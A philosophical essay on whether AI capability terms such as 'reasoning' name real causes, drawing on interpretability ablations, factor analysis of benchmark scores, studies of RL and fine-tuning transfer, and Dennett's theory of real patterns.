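All of these studies start with a named category, such as reasoning. Researchers choose tasks that they already regard as reasoning, and the method identifies whatever is important for those tasks. If they then say that the mechanism confirms the category, they have partly assumed what they wanted to show.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study people. They call a list of the mind's capacities a *cognitive ontology*, and they disagree about whether to revise it based on brain data. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has worked on the Cognitive Atlas, a shared catalogue of these capacities and the tasks that measure them. In 2006 he also warned against "reverse inference", in which researchers conclude from activity in a brain region that someone is using a particular capacity. The inference is weak if the region is not selective,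 meaning that many other capacities also activate it.

The best-known argument for using brain mechanisms to distinguish capacities comes from the patient H.M. After surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides, he could no longer retain new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that "memory" covered two kinds, declarative and procedural, with distinct mechanisms. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver 2004) describes the case but argues that there are limits to inferring two capacities from two mechanisms.

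Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, explain why mechanisms can't settle such questions by themselves. In a stop-signal task, people have to cancel a movement they have begun to prepare. In a Simon task, they have to press a button on one side when a signal appears on the other. Psychologists use both to measure "response inhibition", but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses. Researchers could check whether both tasks engage the same mechanism, but they would have to choose how finely to compare the mechanisms. They would also have to decide where each mechanism ends, just as someone describing an electromagnet has to decide whether its power supply is part of the magnet. Both decisions depend on which capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain, which is what the comparison was meant to establish.

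In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver concludes that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one stops, unavoidably depends partly on convention. He therefore doubts that mechanisms can provide a neutral way to judge scientific categories. Researchers make these decisions about AI models too. Han and colleagues drew the boundary at the top 0.1% of neurons, and de Varda and colleagues at the top 1%. Han's team found the same pattern with other thresholds, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact boundary.

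Francken and colleagues don't consider the circle vicious, because researchers can return to different tasks from the ones they started with. Scientists who studied heat began with the feeling of hotness and gradually improved their thermometers and their concept of temperature together. Such a process can end with different categories from the ones it began with.

Researchers should be able to go around this circle faster with AI models, because they can run thousands of tasks on the same model and record every neuron. They can also delay using the categories. Han's team grouped their tasks by neuron overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains (0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* goes further by grouping individual examples by the connections they use, without task labels, and treats the groups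 as hypotheses to test.

Neither method fully avoids circularity, because people still choose the data. Han and colleagues took their domains from neuroscience, and they say that many of the tasks have never been tested on human brains. They also observe that predicting the end of a detective novel can require deductive, social and physical reasoning at once. Each of their 46 tasks was meant to belong to a single domain, so the domains may look more separate than they would if the set included mixed tasks.

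Some philosophers would therefore begin with behavior. Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal methods with tests of a model's behavior in many contexts. Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, proposes building the categories from tasks, which she says produces finer, more context-dependent concepts. Applied to AI, this might replace "reasoning" with something like "two-step recall in short factual questions". Such a category would be easier to confirm but less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a model can handle contracts.

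### Confirming, splitting, merging and dropping

A search for mechanisms can change a category in several ways or leave it as it was. No broad capability of language models has yet met all four conditions, so this example of confirmation is hypothetical. Suppose researchers examine a thousand two-step questions about geography, films and chemistry. In most correct answers, they find an intermediate step like the Texas one, and swapping it changes the answer as expected. They don't find it in one-step questions. When the model is wrong, the step is usually missing or contains the wrong item, and the more reliably the step occurs in a model, the higher that model scores. This would be enough to say that "two-step recall" names a cause of the scores, but not yet that "reasoning" does, because reasoning covers much more.

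Studies of the patient H.M. led researchers to split "memory" into distinct kinds. Han's results suggest a similar split of "reasoning" into formal, physical and social reasoning. If this split holds up, an average score across the three could still be useful, but it wouldn't measure a single ability, just as an average of someone's memory for faces and their skill at riding a bicycle wouldn't.

Tasks that look unrelated can also share a mechanism. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a small circuit that tracks how much text remains before a target length. A model uses it both to predict where a tweet quoted in a news article will end and to format tables made of keyboard characters. An evaluator with separate scores for "formatting" and "keeping to a length limit" might therefore be measuring partly the same thing. But a table also needs columns and a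 tweet doesn't, so the discovery is a better reason to add a category for counting down than to merge the two existing ones.

Finding a mechanism can also lead people to stop crediting a system with a capability. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to small head movements that his questioners made without noticing. People stopped crediting him with arithmetic, although his answers had been correct. Researchers might likewise stop crediting an AI model with "spatial reasoning" if they found that it solved every puzzle in a benchmark from some accidental cue in the wording. They could still apply the term to other systems that do the task differently, just as people still credit others with arithmetic.

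### How each side can read the evidence

A realist can say that researchers have begun to find causes that no set of scores could reveal. Replacing Texas with California made the model answer Sacramento, and this result doesn't depend on how anyone defines reasoning. Realists also need not be troubled that nobody has found a single mechanism for reasoning, because they can give up the broad word and defend narrower ones, as scientists did with memory. Today's best models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and might have more unified mechanisms, though so far that is only a hope.

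An instrumentalist can accept all of these experiments and still argue that "reasoning" summarizes performance on a loosely connected set of tasks. Developers announce that a model can reason, but no study has found one thing that the word refers to. Developers don't announce specific features, such as one for Texas, or any of the mechanisms with the best evidence. Even for simple sums, a general measure of uncertainty predicted errors at least as well as the circuit did.

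For now, the instrumentalist has the better account of "reasoning", and the realist has the better account of two-step recall in the cases that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The two sides can still disagree about "formal reasoning", where two tasks share roughly a quarter of their most important neurons. A realist may see the shared neurons as the core of a capability and the rest as specific to each task. An instrumentalist may reply that nobody knows what the shared neurons compute, and that they might only handle numbers and symbols.

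## What happens to a capability when a model is retrained or damaged

If "formal reasoning" names one cause of a model's scores, changing that cause should change all the scores that depend on it. Researchers can test for this by training a model further, which usually raises some scores, or by disabling part of it, which usually lowers some.

### Woodward's criterion of causation

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, defends the view that X causes Y exactly when some possible intervention on X would change Y. In his example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so needle readings and storms go together. But setting the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle doesn't cause storms.

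The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's conditions for an intervention on X:

- It alone determines the value of X.
- It affects Y only through X, if at all.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged.

A drug trial without a placebo can break the second condition. Patients may recover because they expect the drug to work, even if the drug does nothing.

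Researchers can set a single neuron in a model to any value, but they can't change only its reasoning ability. Training on logic puzzles might improve a model's reasoning, but it also teaches the puzzles' answer format, may make the model write out more steps, and may worsen its French. If its scores then rise, any of these changes could be partly responsible.

Woodward requires only that Y would change if the intervention happened, even if nobody could carry it out. But we still need a coherent idea of what changing X would mean. Eronen (2024) argues in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* that psychologists often lack one. People who report "impaired concentration" may have a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or a tendency to drift off topic. These have different causes and effects, so "improve the patient's concentration" doesn't describe a single intervention.

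*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol. The total combines types of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which type one raises. "Reasoning" may also combine abilities that have different effects.

### The proportional-gain test

Even though nobody can set a common factor directly, a single factor would limit how scores can change. Suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the same factor:

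x₁ = 0.8f + e₁ and x₂ = 0.6f + e₂

If training on another task raises f by d and does not change the specific parts e₁ and e₂, the scores rise by 0.8d and 0.6d. The gains are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever d is. If d is 0.5, they are 0.40 and 0.30 standard deviations.

The ratio applies to standard deviations, not percentage points. If the standard deviation of models' scores is 15 points on the first benchmark and 20 points on the second, both gains are 6 points.

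VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove a general version in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*. If a treatment affects test scores only through one factor, then its effect on each test, divided by that test's loading on the factor, must be the same for all the tests. The result also holds for later outcomes. They applied it to a life satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong evidence that a single underlying "life satisfaction" did not account for the pattern.

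If the trained benchmark improves but the other two do not, the training probably changed something specific to the trained task. A common factor may still exist, since the training may not have changed it. If only the first of the other two improves, the training must have affected scores through something other than the common factor.

The test has to leave out the trained benchmark because practice can also improve the part of its score that is specific to that benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and its score rises by 2 standard deviations when d is 0.5. The factor accounts for only 0.45 of that rise, and the other 1.55 comes from learning that kind of question. Including this benchmark would make the gains look disproportionate even though the factor had risen. Other benchmarks with the same answer format can cause the same problem.

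Passing the test doesn't show that the scores reflect a single capability, either. In the earlier Thomson example, the three tests drew on 60, 50 and 40 of 100 independent elements. If training gives a model ten missing elements at random, its scores rise by 1.55, 1.41 and 1.26 standard deviations on average. These gains are exactly proportional to the loadings of 0.77, 0.71 and 0.63, even though the example includes no general ability. They would not be proportional if the training mainly added elements used in law.

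The loadings also come from differences between models, so the test assumes that training moves a single model along the same dimension on which models differ. Borsboom warned against this inference from population to individual.

Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analyzed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Scores on tests such as arranging blocks rose more than their loadings on the general factor, *g*, predicted, and scores on verbal tests rose less. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* similarly links schooling to better scores on specific subtests rather than to a higher *g*. Neither study was a randomized experiment, but both suggest that people's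 scores can change for reasons other than a change in *g*.

### What mathematics training does to other scores

Companies train models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else has written. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that earn a reward.

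Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two training methods by training two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned from a larger model's correct solutions, and the other received a reward whenever its own final answer was right.

| Benchmark | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
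|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training both raised the planning score by more than 50 points, so the original model may have failed for a simple reason, such as its answer format. On science, coding and medicine, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 9.5 points and supervised training by only 0.9. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 published models, though these also differed in other ways.

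Supervised training raised the science score by 13 points and lowered the coding score by 8. A rise in a single factor can't explain both changes if both benchmarks load on it positively. A realist could reply that the model's reasoning improved while something specific to coding got worse, for example if its long reasoning left too little room for the program. The realist could then keep the factor, but would have to accept that the training also changed something else.

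Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised training because it disturbs the model less. On mathematics, their measure of how far the model's internal activity shifted was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after supervised training. But on benchmarks that need little reasoning, the shifts were nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2), although the supervised model had lost far more accuracy there. The measure therefore doesn't explain the largest difference between the two methods. Another possible explanation is that the reinforcement learning model was trained on its own outputs, while the supervised model was trained on text it had not generated.

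In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the training subject instead of the method. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 examples from a different subject (mathematics, science, logic or mixed puzzles). The logic examples were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

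| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Neither the logic model nor the puzzle model was trained on MATH500 or GPQA, so we can apply the proportional-gain test to these two benchmarks without knowing any loadings. If one factor causes both scores, the ratio of the gains should be the same after either kind of training. It was 1.8 after logic training and 1.0 after puzzle training.

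The copies' starting scores on MATH500 ranged from 36% to 42%, so the measurements are noisy, but giving every copy the same starting score barely changes the two ratios. The GPQA scores are a bigger problem. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, but the models started at around 10%, which means they must often have failed to give a valid answer. Much of the gain could come from learning to answer properly, which puzzle training may teach better than logic training. The result is therefore evidence that a single factor is not the only route to better scores, but it provides little evidence about scientific reasoning.

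The gains on MATH500 depended surprisingly little on the subject of the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but the reverse effect was small.

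### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning

If training on chat prompts improves mathematics, the model may have known the mathematics already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is generally true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They compared models before and after such training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

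1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. The team concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce and doesn't give them new ways to reason.

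Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The team therefore read the working for some of the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 such problems on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid working. Coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program must pass all its tests.

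Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a lower pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt is probably around 1/8, and success within 256 attempts is already practically certain. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it fails on other problems. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

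They also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more problems were lost. This is weak evidence of new ability, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some problems will therefore move between "unsolvable" and "solvable" by chance. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it found a higher average, which chance wouldn't be expected to produce. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

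Other replies leave more of Yue's argument standing:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but not when the model had first studied solutions to the same questions. However, 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raises pass@256 by adding guidance from a teacher. Yue and colleagues already accept that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger model's solutions, so this doesn't contradict them.
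- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) protects problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the benefit comes from not losing them, and the paper accepts that the method can't add solutions the base model lacked.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete all 20 in 0.08% of attempts, and has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem in 36% of attempts. It can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before, although the training taught it no new kind of step.

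Whether training gave the model a new capability depends on what "having" a capability means. On Harding and Sharadin's standard, which requires reliable success, a base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts lacks the capability, and training that makes it reliable creates it. Yue and colleagues count a single success among many attempts as enough, so on their standard the model had the capability before training. An instrumentalist can report the success rate for each number of attempts and treat the question of whether the model gained a capability as a choice of words.

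A realist will want to know what changed inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training altered the model's output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits Yue's account, but a model's representation of errors is only a small part of what people call reasoning. The models in Yue's study had at most 32 billion parameters, and longer training of larger models may do more than sharpen existing capabilities.

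### When training reveals a capability and when it installs one

Training *reveals* a capability if the model already had what a task needs and the training only removes an obstacle, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Training *installs* a capability if it supplies something the model lacked. The amount of training doesn't show which has happened. A dozen examples can teach a model the opening hours of an invented shop, which it can't have known. But if a model starts answering varied chemistry questions after a dozen examples, it must have learned most of the chemistry earlier, because so few examples can't contain a chemistry course.

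The test is whether the examples contain the missing information. Puzzles about liars contain no geometry or algebra, so a model that gains 24 points on MATH500 from training on them must be relying mostly on mathematics it had already learned. Yang and colleagues explain their result this way, suggesting that the model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining but much less logic of this kind.

Comparing models can support the same conclusion. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the same examples of following instructions made the Qwen models better at mathematics but not the Llama model, so the Qwen models' gains must depend on something they had learned earlier.

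In Yang's experiment, training on logic may have given the model a new skill. Accuracy on the logic test rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but reached at most 33% after training on anything else. Even here, the base model could already have been able to solve most of the puzzles occasionally. Letting it attempt each puzzle hundreds of times, or giving it worked examples in the prompt, would help show whether it could.

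In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of revealing a latent capability in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. At a certain stage of training, the models still drew the wrong thing when prompted, but drew small blue circles if the researchers systematically altered their internal activity. The ordinary prompt began to work only later in training.

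Realists have the simple explanation that the models could combine size and color before a prompt could make them do so. Instrumentalists have to widen the set of tests to include altered models, and a model's capabilities then depend on which alterations count. Allowing any alteration would make the word "capability" useless, since enough changes to the weights could turn any network into any other network of the same design. Safety evaluators face this problem when they fine-tune a model to check whether it is really unable to do something dangerous.

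### Damaging part of a model

*Ablation* means disabling part of a network, for instance by setting some neurons' outputs to zero. If a capability has its own mechanism, disabling that mechanism should impair the tasks that need it and spare the rest. Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern for broad domains such as formal and social reasoning, since disabling the neurons for one task impaired performance in that task's domain far more than in the others.

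If damage impairs one task and spares another, the spared task may just be easier. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource, and a model needs 60 units of it for proofs and 30 for sums. A model that has 100 units and loses 50 will fail at proofs and still do sums. But no loss of this resource could make the model fail at sums and still do proofs. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one kind of damage impairs only the first task and another kind impairs only the second. A double dissociation is also an extreme failure of the proportional-gain test, because lowering a single factor should lower both scores.

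A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that each task has its own mechanism. In the Thomson example, mathematics uses 60 elements and coding uses 50, with 30 in common. Disabling the 30 elements that only mathematics uses halves the average mathematics score and leaves coding untouched. Disabling the 20 that only coding uses lowers the coding score by 40% and leaves mathematics untouched. The dissociation is perfect, even though the two tasks share many elements and neither set of elements works as a unit. Someone who can choose which neurons to disable can often produce such a result.

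Disabling some neurons can also disrupt other parts of a network. Later layers are trained on the normal outputs of earlier ones. If a researcher sets those outputs to zero, the later layers receive values that didn't occur in training, and the model may fail at tasks that didn't depend on the disabled neurons. The ablation then violates Woodward's condition that an intervention should affect the result only through the variable being tested. Conversely, other parts of the network may compensate for the loss and make an important component look unnecessary. Researchers can reduce the first problem by replacing outputs with their usual average instead of zero, and can check for it by disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

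The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* describes how, between 2022 and 2025, researchers repeatedly proposed interventions to locate functions in language models, and later work showed that the interventions had measured something else. Its author had criticized one popular method as not precise enough and proposed another. The essay concludes that such interventions remain arbitrary until researchers tie them to human judgments that others can reproduce. This seems too strong for claims about behavior, since anyone can check whether disabling certain neurons lowers a score, but it is a fair warning against then concluding that the neurons were for "social reasoning".

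### Which capability words hold up

Evidence suggests that training changes more than a single general ability. Supervised training on mathematics moved science and coding scores in opposite directions, and logic and puzzle training improved two other benchmarks in different proportions. A general factor could still be one of several causes.

"Reasoning" has a similar problem. Yang's logic model became almost perfect at its own puzzles, but its score on the mixed puzzles rose only from 3% to 6%. Most people would say that both kinds of puzzle require reasoning, so they would expect a larger gain on the mixed puzzles if the word named a single skill that improves with practice.

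Even "mathematical ability" may be too broad to count as one ability. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, supervised training raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 13% to 52%, while the score on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, fell from 28% to 25%. A scoring or format problem might explain the fall, but someone would have to show that before treating the two benchmarks as measures of the same ability.

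Han's ablations give some support to the categories "formal reasoning" and "social reasoning", although training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points. The evidence is clearest for narrower categories, such as "grammatical number". In the earlier experiment, erasing information about singular and plural impaired verb agreement, which suggests that the term names something the model uses.

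## Capabilities as real patterns

A broad word like "reasoning" might help people predict what models will do even if it doesn't name a single cause. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that words of this kind can describe something real. His subject was beliefs, which many philosophers thought must either be as real as viruses or not exist at all. Dennett compared them to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but an engineer can use it to work out whether a crane will tip over. He contrasted this with the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but useless for predicting anything.

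### Noisy bars and gliders

Dennett's test for a real pattern uses six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. The same computer program made all six by printing ten rows that alternate between ten black dots and ten white dots, which form five black bars, and then changing some dots at random. The share of changed dots ranges from 1% to 50%.

Transmitting one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. An efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits with 1% of the dots wrong, about 420 with 10% wrong, and about 730 with 25% wrong. With 50% wrong it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The bars are therefore real in five of the pictures but not in the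 noisiest one.

A sender who doesn't care about individual dots can transmit only "bars with 25% noise", which is a far shorter message. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. If both make money, both patterns are real. Which one is better to use depends on how much errors cost and how much calculation each pattern takes.

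His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three "on" neighbors out of eight is on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and any other square is off. Five "on" squares in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one square down and one to the right after four ticks. To find out where it will be after 40 ticks, one could apply the rule to all 400 squares of a 20-by-20 board 40 times, which takes 16,000 steps, or simply move the glider ten squares diagonally. The shortcut fails if other "on" squares get in the way.

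In the Game of Life, the rule and the squares account for everything that happens. A glider is only an arrangement of squares, but talking about gliders is an excellent way to predict what will happen. A capability could likewise be real without being a separate component of a network.

### A stricter test

Dennett's test counts a great many patterns as real. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter version in a 2007 book. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez summarize the aim of this version as a non-redundancy principle, under which a pattern is real only if a complete description of the data requires it. Ladyman and Ross also require that a real pattern support predictions about unobserved cases.

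They add that what exists depends on the scale of description. According to *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology*, they call the combined view "Rainforest Realism" and apply it to sciences other than fundamental physics. Scale also matters for benchmarks. In Shi and colleagues' study of agents, a single component described scores on whole benchmarks much better than it did results on individual tasks.

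Suñé and Martínez found that the definition counts some redundant patterns as real. Suppose someone describes each AI model by its general ability and the number of letters in its name. The pair carries information about the scores and is far shorter than the full table, so the definition counts it as real, even though the number of letters adds nothing useful. They would drop a pattern if a simpler one allows as much compression by itself as the two allow together. General ability alone does as well as the pair, so the pair is redundant.

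### What two factors save

These tests can be applied to BenchPress, the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos use to predict missing scores. Their table contains 2,604 scores. BenchPress describes each of the 84 models with two numbers and each of the 133 benchmarks with two more, for a total of 434 numbers. It also needs an average for each model, and an average and a spread for each benchmark, which adds 350. The resulting 784 numbers are 30% as many as the scores in the table, and BenchPress uses the same numbers to predict the scores for the 8,568 empty cells.

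These predictions are typically off by 4.6 points on hidden scores, compared with 10 points for predictions from benchmark averages alone. Recovering the exact scores requires adding a correction to each prediction. Halving the errors saves about one bit per correction, so reducing them from 10 points to 4.6 saves log₂(10/4.6), or about 1.1 bits. This saves about 2,900 bits over the whole table, compared with the roughly 26,000 bits needed to list the scores directly to one decimal place.

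However, this improvement over benchmark averages requires 518 extra numbers: the 434 and the model averages. It shortens the overall description only if each of them takes less than 5.6 bits, which is enough to distinguish about 50 values. That seems feasible, especially since the errors should be smaller on scores that BenchPress was already given. The two-factor pattern is then probably real by Dennett's test, but it saves only a modest number of bits if every score has to be exact.

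It is much larger for a buyer who needs only rough scores, though the errors will sometimes lead to a wrong choice. On a typical benchmark, the predictions ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart. The pattern also persisted as the table grew. By August 2026 the table had 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores, and the typical error was 4.4 points.

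Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because they predicted hidden scores best, not because they gave the shortest description. Accurate prediction and short description are different goals, though they often lead to the same choice. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's appeal to compression and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

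Treating "reasoning" as something separate from the general factor is justified only if it makes the description shorter or the predictions better. All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor in the same direction, so that factor is general. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the second factor a "domain lean". It has coding and tests with very long texts toward one end, and competition mathematics and web search toward the other. Most people would say that both coding and competition mathematics require reasoning, so the word doesn't fit either end. A third factor would add another 217 numbers to the description, and it made predictions worse, so this table doesn't justify treating "reasoning" separately.

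Formal reasoning might count as a real pattern in other data. Suñé and Martínez count a pattern as real if at least one dataset requires it. Han and colleagues' records of which neurons matter for which tasks are a good candidate, because arithmetic, logic and code formed a group in those records. A short description of them would probably have to mention "formal reasoning" or something like it.

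### Whether too much counts as real

Newer and larger models tend to score higher, so release date and parameter count can also be used to compress the scores. "Newer models score higher" is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's test.

Suñé and Martínez's stricter test doesn't clearly exclude a model's release date. Adding details of each model to Zhu's three factors didn't improve the predictions of scores, so such details may be superfluous once the factors are known. But Suñé and Martínez drop a pattern only in favor of a simpler one, and a release month is simpler than three fitted numbers, so the date would stay.

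This is a problem only if every real pattern in the scores has to be a capability. Dennett can say that the trend over time is real but that we shouldn't call it an ability. But then calling the first factor "general ability" requires evidence beyond compression, since the factor might mostly reflect the size of developers' budgets.

The choice of data causes a more serious problem. Suñé and Martínez point out that one can make any random string a real pattern by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but leave open what that requires. Benchmarks come from actual research, but people choose which ones to write. If a company published twenty near-identical tests of one narrow trick, skill at that trick would become a prominent pattern in the scores. Compression doesn't determine which tests belong in the table, so someone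 still has to decide.

### Whether a pattern can be a cause

Some readers of Dennett's draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its color or lettering does.

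The example is convincing because the owner could change the words and see whether the crowd changes. Many predictive patterns would fail such a test. Holding back a finished model for six months changes its release date but not its answers. Release date predicts scores as Woodward's barometer predicts storms, without causing them. Compression therefore isn't enough to show that a pattern is a cause, and a capability word still has to pass the earlier tests of training and damaging the model.

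Under Woodward's criterion, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. A glider in the Game of Life meets this criterion because removing it changes what happens later on the board. The glider is a cause even though the individual squares determine everything that happens, and removing it just means switching some of them off. In the same way, a capability could cause a model's answers even though it consists entirely of weights and activations.

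### Between realism and instrumentalism

Dennett's critics have read him in opposite ways. He quotes Peter Smith, who considers centers of gravity useful but strictly false simplifications, and Fred Dretske, who is a realist about them. Both thought they were disagreeing with Dennett. He calls his view "mild realism", but ends by declining to say whether it is a sort of realism or instrumentalism.

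Dennett's disagreement with Fodor shows how mild his realism is. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior also exists as structures in the brain, just as the bars in Dennett's first pictures existed in perfect form before his program added noise. Dennett made another set of pictures to show that bars can arise differently. He scattered dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced lines, then repeatedly picked a tiny strip at random and gave all its dots the majority color. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, though he had never drawn any.

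General ability could be like either set of pictures. One capability might produce the scores, with the quirks of each benchmark added on top, or Thomson's many small elements might produce them together. Dennett would call the general factor a real pattern in both cases. A realist about general ability wants to know which case is actual, and Dennett's view doesn't settle that.

The real-patterns view also differs slightly from instrumentalism. Dennett treats each picture as showing part of a much larger body of data, so a capability can extend to questions that nobody has asked. Whether those data have a short description depends on the data, not on anyone's interests. Two models can share the pattern even if their mechanisms differ, which is a case of multiple realizability. An instrumentalist could accept all of this and still deny that the pattern causes the scores.

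Dennett is less of a realist when two good descriptions conflict. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival accounts of someone's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Rotating factors is similar, because it leaves every model's expected scores unchanged. Dennett thought that rival accounts could also make different predictions, each right in some cases and wrong in others, with no deeper fact to determine which account is correct. BenchPress and a method based on pairwise correlations are close to an example of this. Their typical errors are almost equal, but they can predict different values for a particular score. Running the benchmark shows which prediction is closer, but if neither method is consistently more accurate, Dennett would see no reason to call one of them the true account of what models can do.

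### From beliefs to capabilities

Philosophers have applied Dennett's ideas to language models mainly in arguments about minds. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, argues that we attribute mental states because it is useful. If we see someone running toward a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus, and can predict that she will wave to the driver. A user who thinks that a chatbot has confused two people with the same name knows how to rephrase the question. On this view, whether we should attribute understanding to a language model depends on how useful doing so is, not on whether the model actually has it. Scientists may be more reluctant than users to attribute understanding, because they also want their descriptions to fit with other accepted theories.

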